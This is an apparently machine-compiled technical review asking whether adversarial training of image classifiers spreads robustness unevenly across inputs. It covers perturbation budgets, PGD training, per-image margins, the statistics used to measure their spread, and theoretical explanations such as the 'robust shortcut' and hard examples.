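# Does adversarial training make robustness more uneven across inputs?

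## Adversarial training and the margin of a single input

Adversarial training makes image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed set, more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Standard training fits a classifier to unmodified images, while adversarial training fits it to images that an algorithm has altered to raise the classifier's error. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that adversarial training moves the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes, away from most images. Since this claim covers only most images, others may gain little or nothing. Determining whether adversarial training makes robustness more uneven therefore requires looking at individual images, and the basic quantity is an image's margin, its distance to the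 decision boundary.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

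The attack uses the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, to determine whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. It then changes every pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method and explained its success with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a change of ε in each input can shift the output by εmn. An image has thousands of inputs, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

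Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input by setting a perturbation budget, ε, on the norm of the perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing just one value by 8/255 gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.03.

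The budget is largely a matter of custom. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) listed 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 and knew of no published reason for these values.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. Write θ for the weights of the network, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The aim is to find

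min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attack: for each image, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training: choose weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Since the objective is an average, it has no term for how evenly the loss falls across images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and corrects it each time:

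xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ε was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, α was 2, and the attack ran for seven steps. One training step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
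2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that now differs from the original by more than 8. Do this seven times, with the weights held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels, and update the weights to reduce its average over the batch.

The attack starts afresh on the next batch, against a slightly different network. Changing the weights in the third step also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that this step reduces the min-max objective. For smooth losses, a result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima,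 but Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The strength of the attack in the second step matters a great deal. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step attack at ε = 8 and to 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

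Adversarial training is still widely regarded as one of the most effective defences, according to *S2O* (2026). It also still has limits. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) lists the computation it requires and the lack of any guarantee against all types of attack, and *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) states that robustly trained models remain much less accurate under attack than on clean images.

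### The margin

The margin of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction f(x):

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An image with an ℓ∞ margin of 3/255 keeps its label under every perturbation smaller than 3/255, but some perturbation of about that size changes the label. The margin is specific to one image and one classifier, whereas the experimenter picks a single perturbation budget for all images.

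For a two-class linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the margin of an input x in the ℓ2 norm is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 length of w. In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute weights. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that changing the norm therefore multiplies every margin of a linear classifier by the same constant. If one image lies twice as far from the boundary as another in ℓ2, it also lies twice as far in ℓ∞.

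This proportionality fails when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, each at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The points are equally robust in ℓ2, but their ℓ∞ distances to the parabola differ. A claim about uneven margins is therefore incomplete unless the norm is specified.

A misclassified image is not robust in any useful sense, however far it lies from the decision boundary, so studies must choose how to define its margin. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) uses a signed margin, which is the distance d(x) to the boundary if the prediction is correct and −d(x) if it is wrong. With two classes, a signed margin of −3/255 means that a perturbation of 3/255 would correct the mistake, but with more classes the nearest boundary may lead only to another wrong label. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead defines the margin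 as the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, which is zero for every misclassified input. A misclassified image 3/255 from the boundary can therefore count as 3/255 (the unsigned distance), −3/255 or 0, and this choice alone can change the measured spread.

Exact margins are intractable for deep networks, so researchers estimate them with attacks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* cautions that the margin is a good indicator of vulnerable inputs in robust models but means little in brittle ones. This caveat matters for comparisons with standard training.

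### Robust accuracy as one point on a distribution

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An input passes this test if the classifier labels it correctly and its margin exceeds ε, that is, if its signed margin s exceeds ε. Let F be the cumulative distribution of signed margins, so that F(t) is the share of inputs with s no larger than t. Then

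robust accuracy at ε = P(s > ε) = 1 − F(ε),

and ordinary accuracy is the same expression at ε = 0. A robust accuracy of 46% at 8/255 means that 46% of the signed margins lie above 8/255 and 54% do not. The ones above could all be 9/255 or all be 30/255, and the ones below could sit just short of the budget or close to zero.

Risse and colleagues illustrated the problem with two classifiers that both separate a toy data set perfectly. At a budget of ε, the first has a robust error of 50% and the second has none. At 2ε, the first still has an error of 50%, but the second has 100% because all its margins lie between ε and 2ε. They warned that a training procedure could produce this pattern by moving the boundary just past the budget. In some digit and clothing classifiers trained with a mixture of adversarial training and margin regularisation, the error curve changed slope near the training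 budget, which may be a sign of this effect.

A real case appears in the CIFAR-10 results of Ding and colleagues, who trained one network with PGD at 8/255 and another at 16/255. They counted an image as robust only if it withstood all 320 attacks in their test set-up. At a test budget of 8/255 the two networks nearly tie, with robust accuracies of 46.47% and 46.09%. Subtracting the accuracies at successive budgets gives the share of images in each range of margins:

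| ℓ∞ margin of the image | PGD training at 8/255 | PGD training at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 14.86% | 31.14% |
| Up to 8/255 | 38.67% | 22.77% |
| Between 8/255 and 16/255 | 34.14% | 23.36% |
| Above 16/255 | 12.33% | 22.73% |

The network with the larger training budget has more images at both extremes, with over twice as many outright errors and nearly twice as many images that withstand 16/255. The mean margins are close, at roughly 8.1/255 for the first network and 8.8/255 for the second, but the standard deviations are about 6.6/255 and 9.0/255. These are rough estimates that count misclassified images as zero and interpolate linearly between the published accuracies up to 32/255. Part of the gap in standard deviation comes from the second network's larger number of misclassified images, but robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show the difference in spread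 at all.

Reporting a single budget was nonetheless common. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

### Three meanings of "more uneven"

The claim that adversarial training makes robustness more uneven can mean at least three things. The absolute spread of margins, measured by the standard deviation, may grow. The spread relative to the average margin, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), may grow. Or the lower tail may become heavier, with more inputs at very small margins. An invented example with four images, with margins in units of 1/255, shows how one of these can happen without the others.

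| Classifier | Margins | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Every margin triples | 6, 6, 6, 30 | 12 | 10.4 | 0.87 | 6 |
| One image falls behind | 1, 9, 9, 9 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| One image gains most | 3, 3, 3, 33 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 1.24 | 3 |

When every margin triples, the absolute spread also triples, but the relative spread stays the same and the weakest images become three times as robust. When one image falls behind, the standard deviation stays the same and the coefficient of variation drops by almost half, so neither statistic shows that the image has become easier to attack. When one image gains most, both measures of spread rise although no margin has shrunk. In this last case, the smallest margin grows in absolute terms, from 2 to 3, but shrinks relative to the mean,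 from half of it to less than a third.

Growth in absolute spread is the easiest of the three to satisfy. In the 2020 measurements by Risse and colleagues, a small CIFAR-10 network with standard training had a robust error of 99% at 4/255. If misclassified images count as having zero margin, nearly all its margins were between 0 and 4/255, so they could not differ by much. The adversarially trained version had a robust error of 38% at 1/255 and 92% at 8/255, so over a third of its images had margins within 1/255, while 8% had margins above 8/255. Some such widening is hard to avoid when the average margin rises from almost nothing, and it would occur even if every margin grew by the same proportion. Growth in relative spread or in the lower tail would be stronger evidence that adversarial training favours some inputs over others.

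## Ways to measure how unevenly robustness is spread

To test whether adversarial training increases the relative spread of margins or thickens their lower tail, researchers score the robustness of each image and summarise the scores in a statistic. Errors in the scores can distort this statistic when they affect some images more than others. An attack that overestimates every margin by 10% leaves the coefficient of variation unchanged, but one that fails badly on one image in five can make an evenly robust classifier look very uneven.

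### Upper bounds from minimum-norm attacks

PGD tries to maximize the loss within a fixed budget, so it gives a yes-or-no result at one distance. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) draws this distinction between the two families. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and for ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes.

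Any perturbation that changes the label proves that the margin is no larger than the perturbation's size. The margin may be smaller, because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation that also works. Small scores are therefore more trustworthy than large ones. An image whose label changes with a perturbation of 1/255 is fragile, but if the smallest perturbation the attack finds is 20/255, either the image is robust or the attack performed poorly.

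Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, reduce this error by running a pool of attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Different attacks do well on different images, so the pool can give a tighter estimate than any single attack. The estimate is still only an upper bound on the true margin, which may be lower by an unknown amount.

One common check compares the estimated margins with robust accuracy at a standard budget. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ran FAB on 10,000 test images without limiting the distance. They compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for models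 of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This supports the estimates at 8/255 but tests only one point of the distribution. If an attack returned 60/255 for an image with a true margin of 20/255, the error would inflate the measured spread without affecting the check, because both values are above 8/255.

Ngnawé and colleagues also studied the logit margin, a score that takes much less compute to calculate. It is the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs before it converts them to probabilities. In most of the adversarially trained models they tested, images with larger logit margins also tended to have larger input margins. The rank correlation reached about 0.85, but for two CIFAR-10 models it was only 0.28 and 0.43. A good rank correlation is enough to pick out the most fragile images but not to measure spread, since squaring every score would change the coefficient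 of variation without changing the ranks.

### Certified radii and exact verification

A certified radius is a distance from an input within which a proof rules out any change of label, so it is a lower bound on the margin. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines verification as this kind of proof.

Wu and Yu describe a simple way to obtain such a bound. Suppose an image lies at distance m from the decision boundary in the space of the network's internal features, and a change of size 1 in the input can move those features by at most L. Then the margin is at least m/L. L, called the Lipschitz constant, is a single value for the whole network, so it does not reflect how steeply the network responds near a particular image. Two images with equal certified radii can therefore have very different margins. When a certified radius is small, the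 image may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

Exact verification closes the gap between the two bounds, but it is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Verifiers therefore either produce approximate bounds or use much more computation to get a complete answer. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used complete verification on twelve small classifiers of handwritten digits. For each image, they searched ℓ∞ distances from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, for the largest one at which the verifier could prove the label safe. They call this distance the critical ε.

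With two queries running at once, the search took about three and a half hours of processor time per image on average. It can underestimate an image's margin in two ways. The score is the last safe value on the grid, so an image with a true margin of 0.0035 scores 0.003. The verifier can also run out of time or memory between a distance it has proved safe and one at which it has found an adversarial example. The score is then the lower of the two, however wide the gap, but this happened for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network. Complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for the larger networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

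### Directional margin

The directional margin is how far an input must move in one chosen direction before the model's prediction changes. In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) computed it by running fifty steps of PGD, scaling the perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 1, and finding the smallest multiple of it that changed the prediction. This takes little computation, but the direction that raises the loss most within the perturbation budget may not lead to the nearest decision boundary.

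When the boundary is flat, the directional margin in ℓ2 is the margin divided by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the chosen direction and the shortest path to the boundary. Five images that all have a margin of 10, with angles of 0°, 30°, 60°, 75° and 80°, would have directional margins of about 10, 12, 20, 39 and 58. All of this spread comes from the choice of direction. A very large directional margin is therefore weak evidence that an image is robust, although a small one still proves that it is fragile.

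### Adversarial vulnerability

Li and Spratling's main score does not measure distance at all. Adversarial vulnerability is the increase in loss that an attack δ causes:

AV = L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y).

For a small ℓ∞ budget ε, and ignoring the curvature of the loss, an attack can increase the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values. Images where the loss is steep are therefore more vulnerable.

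An attack can raise the loss a lot without changing the predicted label. Take two images in a two-class problem, with the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.60 on the first image and from 0.52 to 0.45 on the second. The first image has the higher vulnerability, 0.50 compared with 0.14, but only the second is misclassified. Vulnerability also depends on how confident the network is. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves every prediction and every margin unchanged but alters the losses, and with them the spread of vulnerability. This makes it harder to compare networks and, to a lesser extent, images within one network.

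Weak attacks make images look more robust on this score than they are, as they do with margins. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the true worst-case increase is never negative, and a negative measurement is a sign of a weak attack. Li and Spratling measured a negative average among the least vulnerable tenth of images late in training, which means that PGD did worse on them, on average, than no attack at all.

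### Adversarial sparsity

Margins measure the distance to the nearest successful perturbation, but not how many others there are. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, give the example of a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy is still 0%, the same as an undefended network's, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining 1%. Their score, adversarial sparsity, measures how much of the allowed region an attacker must typically search before finding a successful perturbation, so it is higher when such perturbations are rarer.

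In ℓ2, for a random direction u, α is the smallest angle at which some perturbation of length ε within α of u succeeds. The sparsity of the image is the average of α over random directions, and it lies between 0 and π radians.

In ℓ∞, the definition counts pixel values. Each of the n values in the image moves up or down by ε, starting with a random pattern of ups and downs. The values are also put in a random order. The attacker can reverse the direction of any of the first m values in that order, and m increases until some choice of reversals succeeds. The sparsity is the average of this m, so it lies between 0 and n.

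Olivier and Raj estimated both versions with a PGD attack confined to the permitted region, a binary search over the region's size, and usually 100 random directions per image. For the ℓ2 version, the scores from different directions had a standard deviation below 0.022, so the standard error for each image is at most about 0.002. This sampling error is small, but a failed attack still makes successful perturbations seem rarer than they are.

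The ℓ∞ count falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of successful perturbations. If k successful patterns are scattered at random among all 2ⁿ patterns, the expected count varies roughly as n − log₂ k. Halving the number of successful perturbations therefore adds only about one pixel value to the count, so a modest spread in counts can correspond to a very large spread in the number of successful perturbations.

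The score can mislead when the successful perturbations are not scattered. Olivier and Raj consider an attack that succeeds whenever the bottom-left pixel value goes up. Half of all patterns then succeed, so an attacker starting from a random pattern needs no reversals half the time. Otherwise, the attacker must reverse values in random order until it reaches that one, which takes about 1,536 steps on average for a CIFAR-10 image. The expected sparsity is therefore about 768. If the same number of successful patterns were scattered at random, it would be less than 1.

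Sparsity covers only perturbations that use the whole budget, so it misses any that succeed only at a smaller size. It also has no natural value for an image without a successful perturbation. Olivier and Raj leave such images out, but mention that they could instead be given the maximum score, π or n.

### Statistics of spread

The table uses five images to show how the summary statistics differ. All five are correctly classified, and margins are in units of 1/255. The second column lists the standard classifier's margins multiplied by 20. The third has the same mean as the second, but its margins are spread less evenly.

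| | Standard training | Every margin times 20 | Uneven gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Smallest margin | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of images below half the mean | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

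Equal proportional gains raise the standard deviation but not the coefficient of variation, as with the tripled margins in the earlier example. The coefficient of variation rises only for the uneven classifier. The two robust classifiers have the same robust accuracy at ε = 8. They also have the same area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which Scionis and colleagues use to rate attacks. This area equals the mean margin, with misclassified images counted as zero, and is 10 for both classifiers.

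The coefficient of variation is only useful when the mean is well above zero. Signed margins are negative for misclassified images, so their mean can be near zero or below it. For example, three images with margins of 5 and two with margins of −7 have a mean of 0.2 and a coefficient of variation of about 29, which has no sensible interpretation. Even when all margins are positive, the coefficient doesn't distinguish between extra spread from very fragile images and extra spread from very robust ones.

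In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025) propose summarising a network by a low quantile of its margins, such as the value that only 5% of correctly classified images fall below. They argue that the mean describes individual images poorly when the variance is high or there are outliers. Their quantile is the inverse of robust accuracy, which is the share of images that withstand a fixed distance.

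The share of images with margins below a fixed threshold depends heavily on the threshold. Among the digit classifiers of Bosman and colleagues, one had a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.012 and another 93%, but at ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% and 66%. Fixed thresholds work especially badly for comparing training methods. In the five-image example, all of the standard classifier's margins are below 1/255, and none of the robust classifiers' margins are. Setting the threshold at half of each classifier's mean margin avoids this problem and separates the uneven classifier from the other two.

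Estimating a low quantile of the margins requires many images. With 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the most fragile 5% of the population. With 100, Kielhöfer and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the 5% quantile runs from the second-smallest margin to the eleventh-smallest. In their tests on three networks that classify digits, they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the higher quantile. About 100 were enough if they assumed that the margins are log-normally distributed, meaning that the logarithms of the margins follow a bell curve.

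That shortcut is risky when comparing standard with adversarial training, because an estimate of the lower tail that assumes one distribution shape could be accurate for one training method and wrong for the other. Bosman and colleagues found that the margins were compatible with a log-normal distribution for 11 of their 12 standard digit classifiers, but not for most of their adversarially trained networks. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) tested approximate margins against a normal distribution, and 25 of 34 networks passed.

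These statistics also don't show which image has which margin. With the uneven classifier in the table, the originally weakest image could have ended up at 1, a fivefold gain compared with a twentyfold gain in the mean. Alternatively, the originally strongest image could have gone from 0.8 to 1. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each image's margin before and after adversarial training.

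### Distortions from the way margins are collected

**Dropping misclassified images.** Bosman and colleagues and Kielhöfer and colleagues include only images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose the uneven classifier gets its weakest image wrong instead of giving it a margin of 1. The coefficient of variation is 0.73 if that image counts as having zero margin, but 0.47 if it is left out, close to the 0.42 of the evenly robust classifier. Dropping misclassified images also removes more images for some training methods than for others. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, it would remove about 13% for the PGD-trained network and 5% for the standard one. Using only images that both networks classify correctly makes the two sets the same, but it still discards the ones on which adversarial training did worst.

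Sparsity has the opposite problem, because Olivier and Raj leave out the most robust images. They suggest that better training may first protect images that had few successful perturbations. Those images then drop out of the calculation, so average sparsity can fall even though the network has improved.

**Capped values.** Any limit on the search distance compresses the upper end of the distribution. With a cap of 12, the coefficient of variation falls from 0.68 to 0.58 for the uneven classifier and from 0.42 to 0.34 for the even one. A very high cap can instead inflate the coefficient of variation. In Li and Spratling's directional margins, where the training budget corresponds to about 1.5, about 14% of images have the maximum value of 50 because no perturbation along the chosen direction changes their label. If all the other images had a directional margin of exactly 3, the coefficient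 of variation would still be about 1.7. Capping doesn't change quantiles below the cap, so they are a safer choice for such data.

**Failed attacks.** An attack that overlooks the nearest boundary can push the estimated spread in either direction. Suppose an attack on the evenly robust classifier returns 30 instead of 13 for one image. The coefficient of variation rises from 0.42 to 0.69, about the same as for the uneven classifier, while the smallest margin and the robust accuracy at ε = 8 do not change. If the attack instead returns 9 rather than 4 for the weakest image, the coefficient falls to 0.29 and the classifier looks more even than it is. A comparison between two networks is therefore unreliable if the attack works better on one than on the other.

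**Coarse distances.** A grid of test distances that suits robust networks can be too coarse for fragile ones. Bosman and colleagues used steps of 0.002, or about 0.5/255, which is as large as the mean margin of the standard classifier in the example. On that grid, its five margins would become 0, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, counting the first as zero because it falls below the smallest distance tested. The coefficient of variation would rise from 0.42 to 0.82 for this classifier but stay at 0.42 for the one with margins 20 times larger. Adversarial training would then seem to have halved the relative spread, even though the true spread was the same for both classifiers.

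**Training images instead of test images.** Li and Spratling measured the spread of vulnerability over the training set. This may differ from the spread users would meet, because adversarial training optimises the network on those same images. Late in training, robustness on new images can fall while the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling, which is called robust overfitting. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the robustness distributions of training and test images, in either standard or adversarially trained networks. However, they had at most about 100 images of each kind per network, so their test would usually detect a difference only if the two cumulative distributions differed by at least about 19 percentage points at some point.

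## Theory: why adversarial training can leave some inputs fragile

Comparing each image's margin before and after adversarial training can show whether some images benefit less than others, but not why. Researchers have offered three explanations, based on the averaging in the training objective, the fixed perturbation budget and the information that difficult images contain. Each explains how adversarial training can leave some inputs fragile, but none proves that margins must be more uneven than after standard training.

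### Averaging and the "robust shortcut"

Adversarial training minimises an average over images, so a large gain on one image can outweigh a loss on another. In 2025 Li and Spratling expressed this trade in terms of gradients. They began with a Taylor expansion of the loss around an unmodified image:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ hⱼₖδⱼδₖ.

Here gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value j, and the hⱼₖ describe its curvature. Within an ℓ∞ budget ε, the term gⱼδⱼ is largest when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ, and it then equals ε|gⱼ|. Assuming that the attack finds this perturbation, and dropping the curvature, gives

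L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε Σⱼ |gⱼ|.

The last term, ε times the sum of the image's gradients, approximates the image's adversarial vulnerability. Ideally, training would shrink every gradient, but the average also falls if some gradients grow, as long as the others shrink by more.

If two images both have gradient sums of 10, and training changes these to 4 and 14 without changing the clean losses, the total falls from 20 to 18 and the objective improves. At ε = 8/255, the first image's vulnerability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, but the second's rises from 0.31 to 0.44. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut. A lower clean loss can also offset a steeper gradient. In this example, the second image's extra 4 units of gradient add about 0.13 to its adversarial loss, so that loss would still fall if the image's clean loss fell by more than this amount.

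A weak training attack adds to the effect. If the attack picks the wrong sign for a pixel value, the corresponding term becomes −ε|gⱼ|, and training can lower the loss by making that slope steeper. Suppose an image's gradient magnitudes sum to 10, and the attack gets the sign right for gradients worth 7 and wrong for the other 3. The attack then raises the loss by 4ε, while a perfect attack would raise it by 10ε. If training increases the wrong-sign gradients from 3 to 5, the rise from the training attack halves to 2ε, but the rise from a perfect attack grows to 12ε. This builds up only if the attack keeps getting the sign wrong for the same gradients. A sign mismatch also doesn't always mean the attack is weak, because on a strongly curved loss the best perturbation may not follow the slopes at the unmodified image.

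The derivation shows that this shortcut exists, but not that training must take it. In the approximate objective, gradient sums of 9 and 9 are as good as 4 and 14, and sums of 4 and 4 are better than either. Leaving the loss steep around one image helps only if the network cannot flatten it around both.

The exact loss also penalises some kinds of unevenness. In a two-class problem, let the lead u be the correct class's logit (the network's raw output for that class) minus the other class's logit. The usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If two attacked images each have a lead of 1, their average loss is 0.31, but if their leads are 3 and −1, it is 0.68, even though the average lead is the same. The approximation leaves out this penalty because it drops the curvature.

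An image that becomes more vulnerable may not have a smaller margin. Suppose the lead u changes linearly around an image, and let S be the sum of the lead's absolute slopes. The ℓ∞ margin is then u/S, while the gradient sum of the loss is (1 − p)S, where p is the probability of the correct class. If u rises from 0.2 to 1 and S from about 22 to 52, the gradient sum rises from 10 to 14, as for the second image above, but the margin also grows, from about 2.3/255 to 4.9/255.

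Standard training minimises only the clean loss, which puts no direct limit on any of these gradients. By the same argument, robustness could therefore be at least as uneven in a standard network. Li and Spratling found that the spread of vulnerability grew during adversarial training, but that finding compares earlier and later stages of adversarial training, not adversarial training with standard training.

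### One budget for every image

In 2018 Ding and colleagues proved a theorem about how a training step changes the margin of a single image. With more than two classes, the lead of the correct class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The lead is positive when the prediction is correct and zero at the decision boundary. The theorem assumes that the training step raises the image's worst-case lead, which is the smallest lead under any perturbation within the budget ε. Its conclusion depends on the image's margin before the step.

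- **Margin above ε.** The worst-case lead is already positive and the step raises it, so the margin is still above ε afterwards.
- **Margin equal to ε.** The worst-case lead is zero, and raising it cannot reduce the margin.
- **Margin below ε.** The worst-case lead is negative. The step makes it less negative, but the margin can grow or shrink.

Ding and colleagues describe the first case as raising a lower bound on the margin. If the worst-case lead was 1 before the step, an attacker must now perturb the input at least as much as before to bring the lead down to 1, and more to bring it to zero. The margin itself can still shrink. With a budget of 8/255, the theorem permits a fall from 12/255 to 9/255 but not to 7/255.

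When the margin is below ε, the same reasoning gives only an upper bound. For example, an image's lead might be 1 with no perturbation, 0 at a distance of 4/255 and −2 at the full budget of 8/255. Two different training steps might each raise the lead at 8/255 to −1.5, but one moves the zero point to 5/255 and the other moves it to 2/255. Both reduce the adversarial loss by the same amount, but the first increases the margin by a quarter and the second halves it. This can happen because training evaluates the loss at the worst point within the budget, which for this image lies beyond the decision boundary. The guarantee applies only if training raises the worst-case lead above zero.

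For the usual training loss, −ln p, the condition is stricter, and Ding and colleagues' guarantee covers only images whose correct class keeps a probability of at least 50% under every allowed perturbation. With ten classes, the most likely class can have a probability just above 10%, so an image can be classified correctly under all of these perturbations and still fall outside the guarantee.

A larger gap between theory and practice is the assumption that the step improves this particular image. Real training steps are designed to reduce the average loss of a batch, and they may raise the loss of some images in it. This happens in the robust shortcut, and it can reduce an image's margin from above ε to below it.

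In Ding and colleagues' experiments, most margins were close to zero at the start of training, so most images began without the guarantee. In theory, then, training should start with a small budget and increase it gradually. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255, training with the full budget from the start gave 10.90% accuracy on unmodified images, about the same as guessing, while raising the budget over the first 50 epochs gave 58.36%. At 8/255, however, the gradual increase did not help. Robust accuracy was 46.19% with it and 46.47% without it. Many images can evidently gain robustness without the guarantee, at least when the budget is moderate.

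Standard training corresponds to ε = 0 in the same theorem, which then guarantees only that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified, with no minimum distance from the boundary. Adversarial training guarantees a minimum distance for some images and not for others, which could widen the gap between them. It could also narrow the relative gap. Once an image has a 99% probability of the correct label under attack, its loss is only 0.01, so further training does little to move the boundary away from it. The remaining images could then catch up, leaving margins bunched just above the budget. The theorem is compatible with both outcomes, although Ding and colleagues did observe a group of margins that stayed near zero throughout training.

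### Hard examples and memorisation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that some images contain little that a robust classifier could use, so the network can only memorise their labels.

Lee and colleagues' first theorem concerns a linear classifier with a hard example close to the boundary and an easy one further away. They measure difficulty by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. For inputs of equal length, this is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the distances are 1 and 4, and an attack moves both examples 1 unit closer to the boundary. Then 1 − p rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard example, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. Lee and colleagues prove that this gap always widens if the hard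 example starts on the correct side of the boundary and the attack is smaller than the average of the two distances.

This result compares clean and attacked inputs under the same weights, not two trained networks. The margins are still 1 and 4, so their spread has not changed. A larger gradient also gives the hard example more influence on the next training step, which might help it. In separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, Lee and colleagues found that the average prediction error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose considerably with the training budget, while the error on the 10,000 easiest stayed small. This fits the theorem, but prediction error does not measure the margin.

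Their main model covers the case where hard examples are part of the training data. Each example belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has three kinds of features. The table gives the features' average values. Every feature that is present also has random noise with variance 1.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example, training | Hard example, test |
|---|---|---|---|
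| One robust feature | ηy | absent | absent |
| Many non-robust features | βηy each | βηy each | βηy each |
| One memorisation feature | absent | ηy | βηy |

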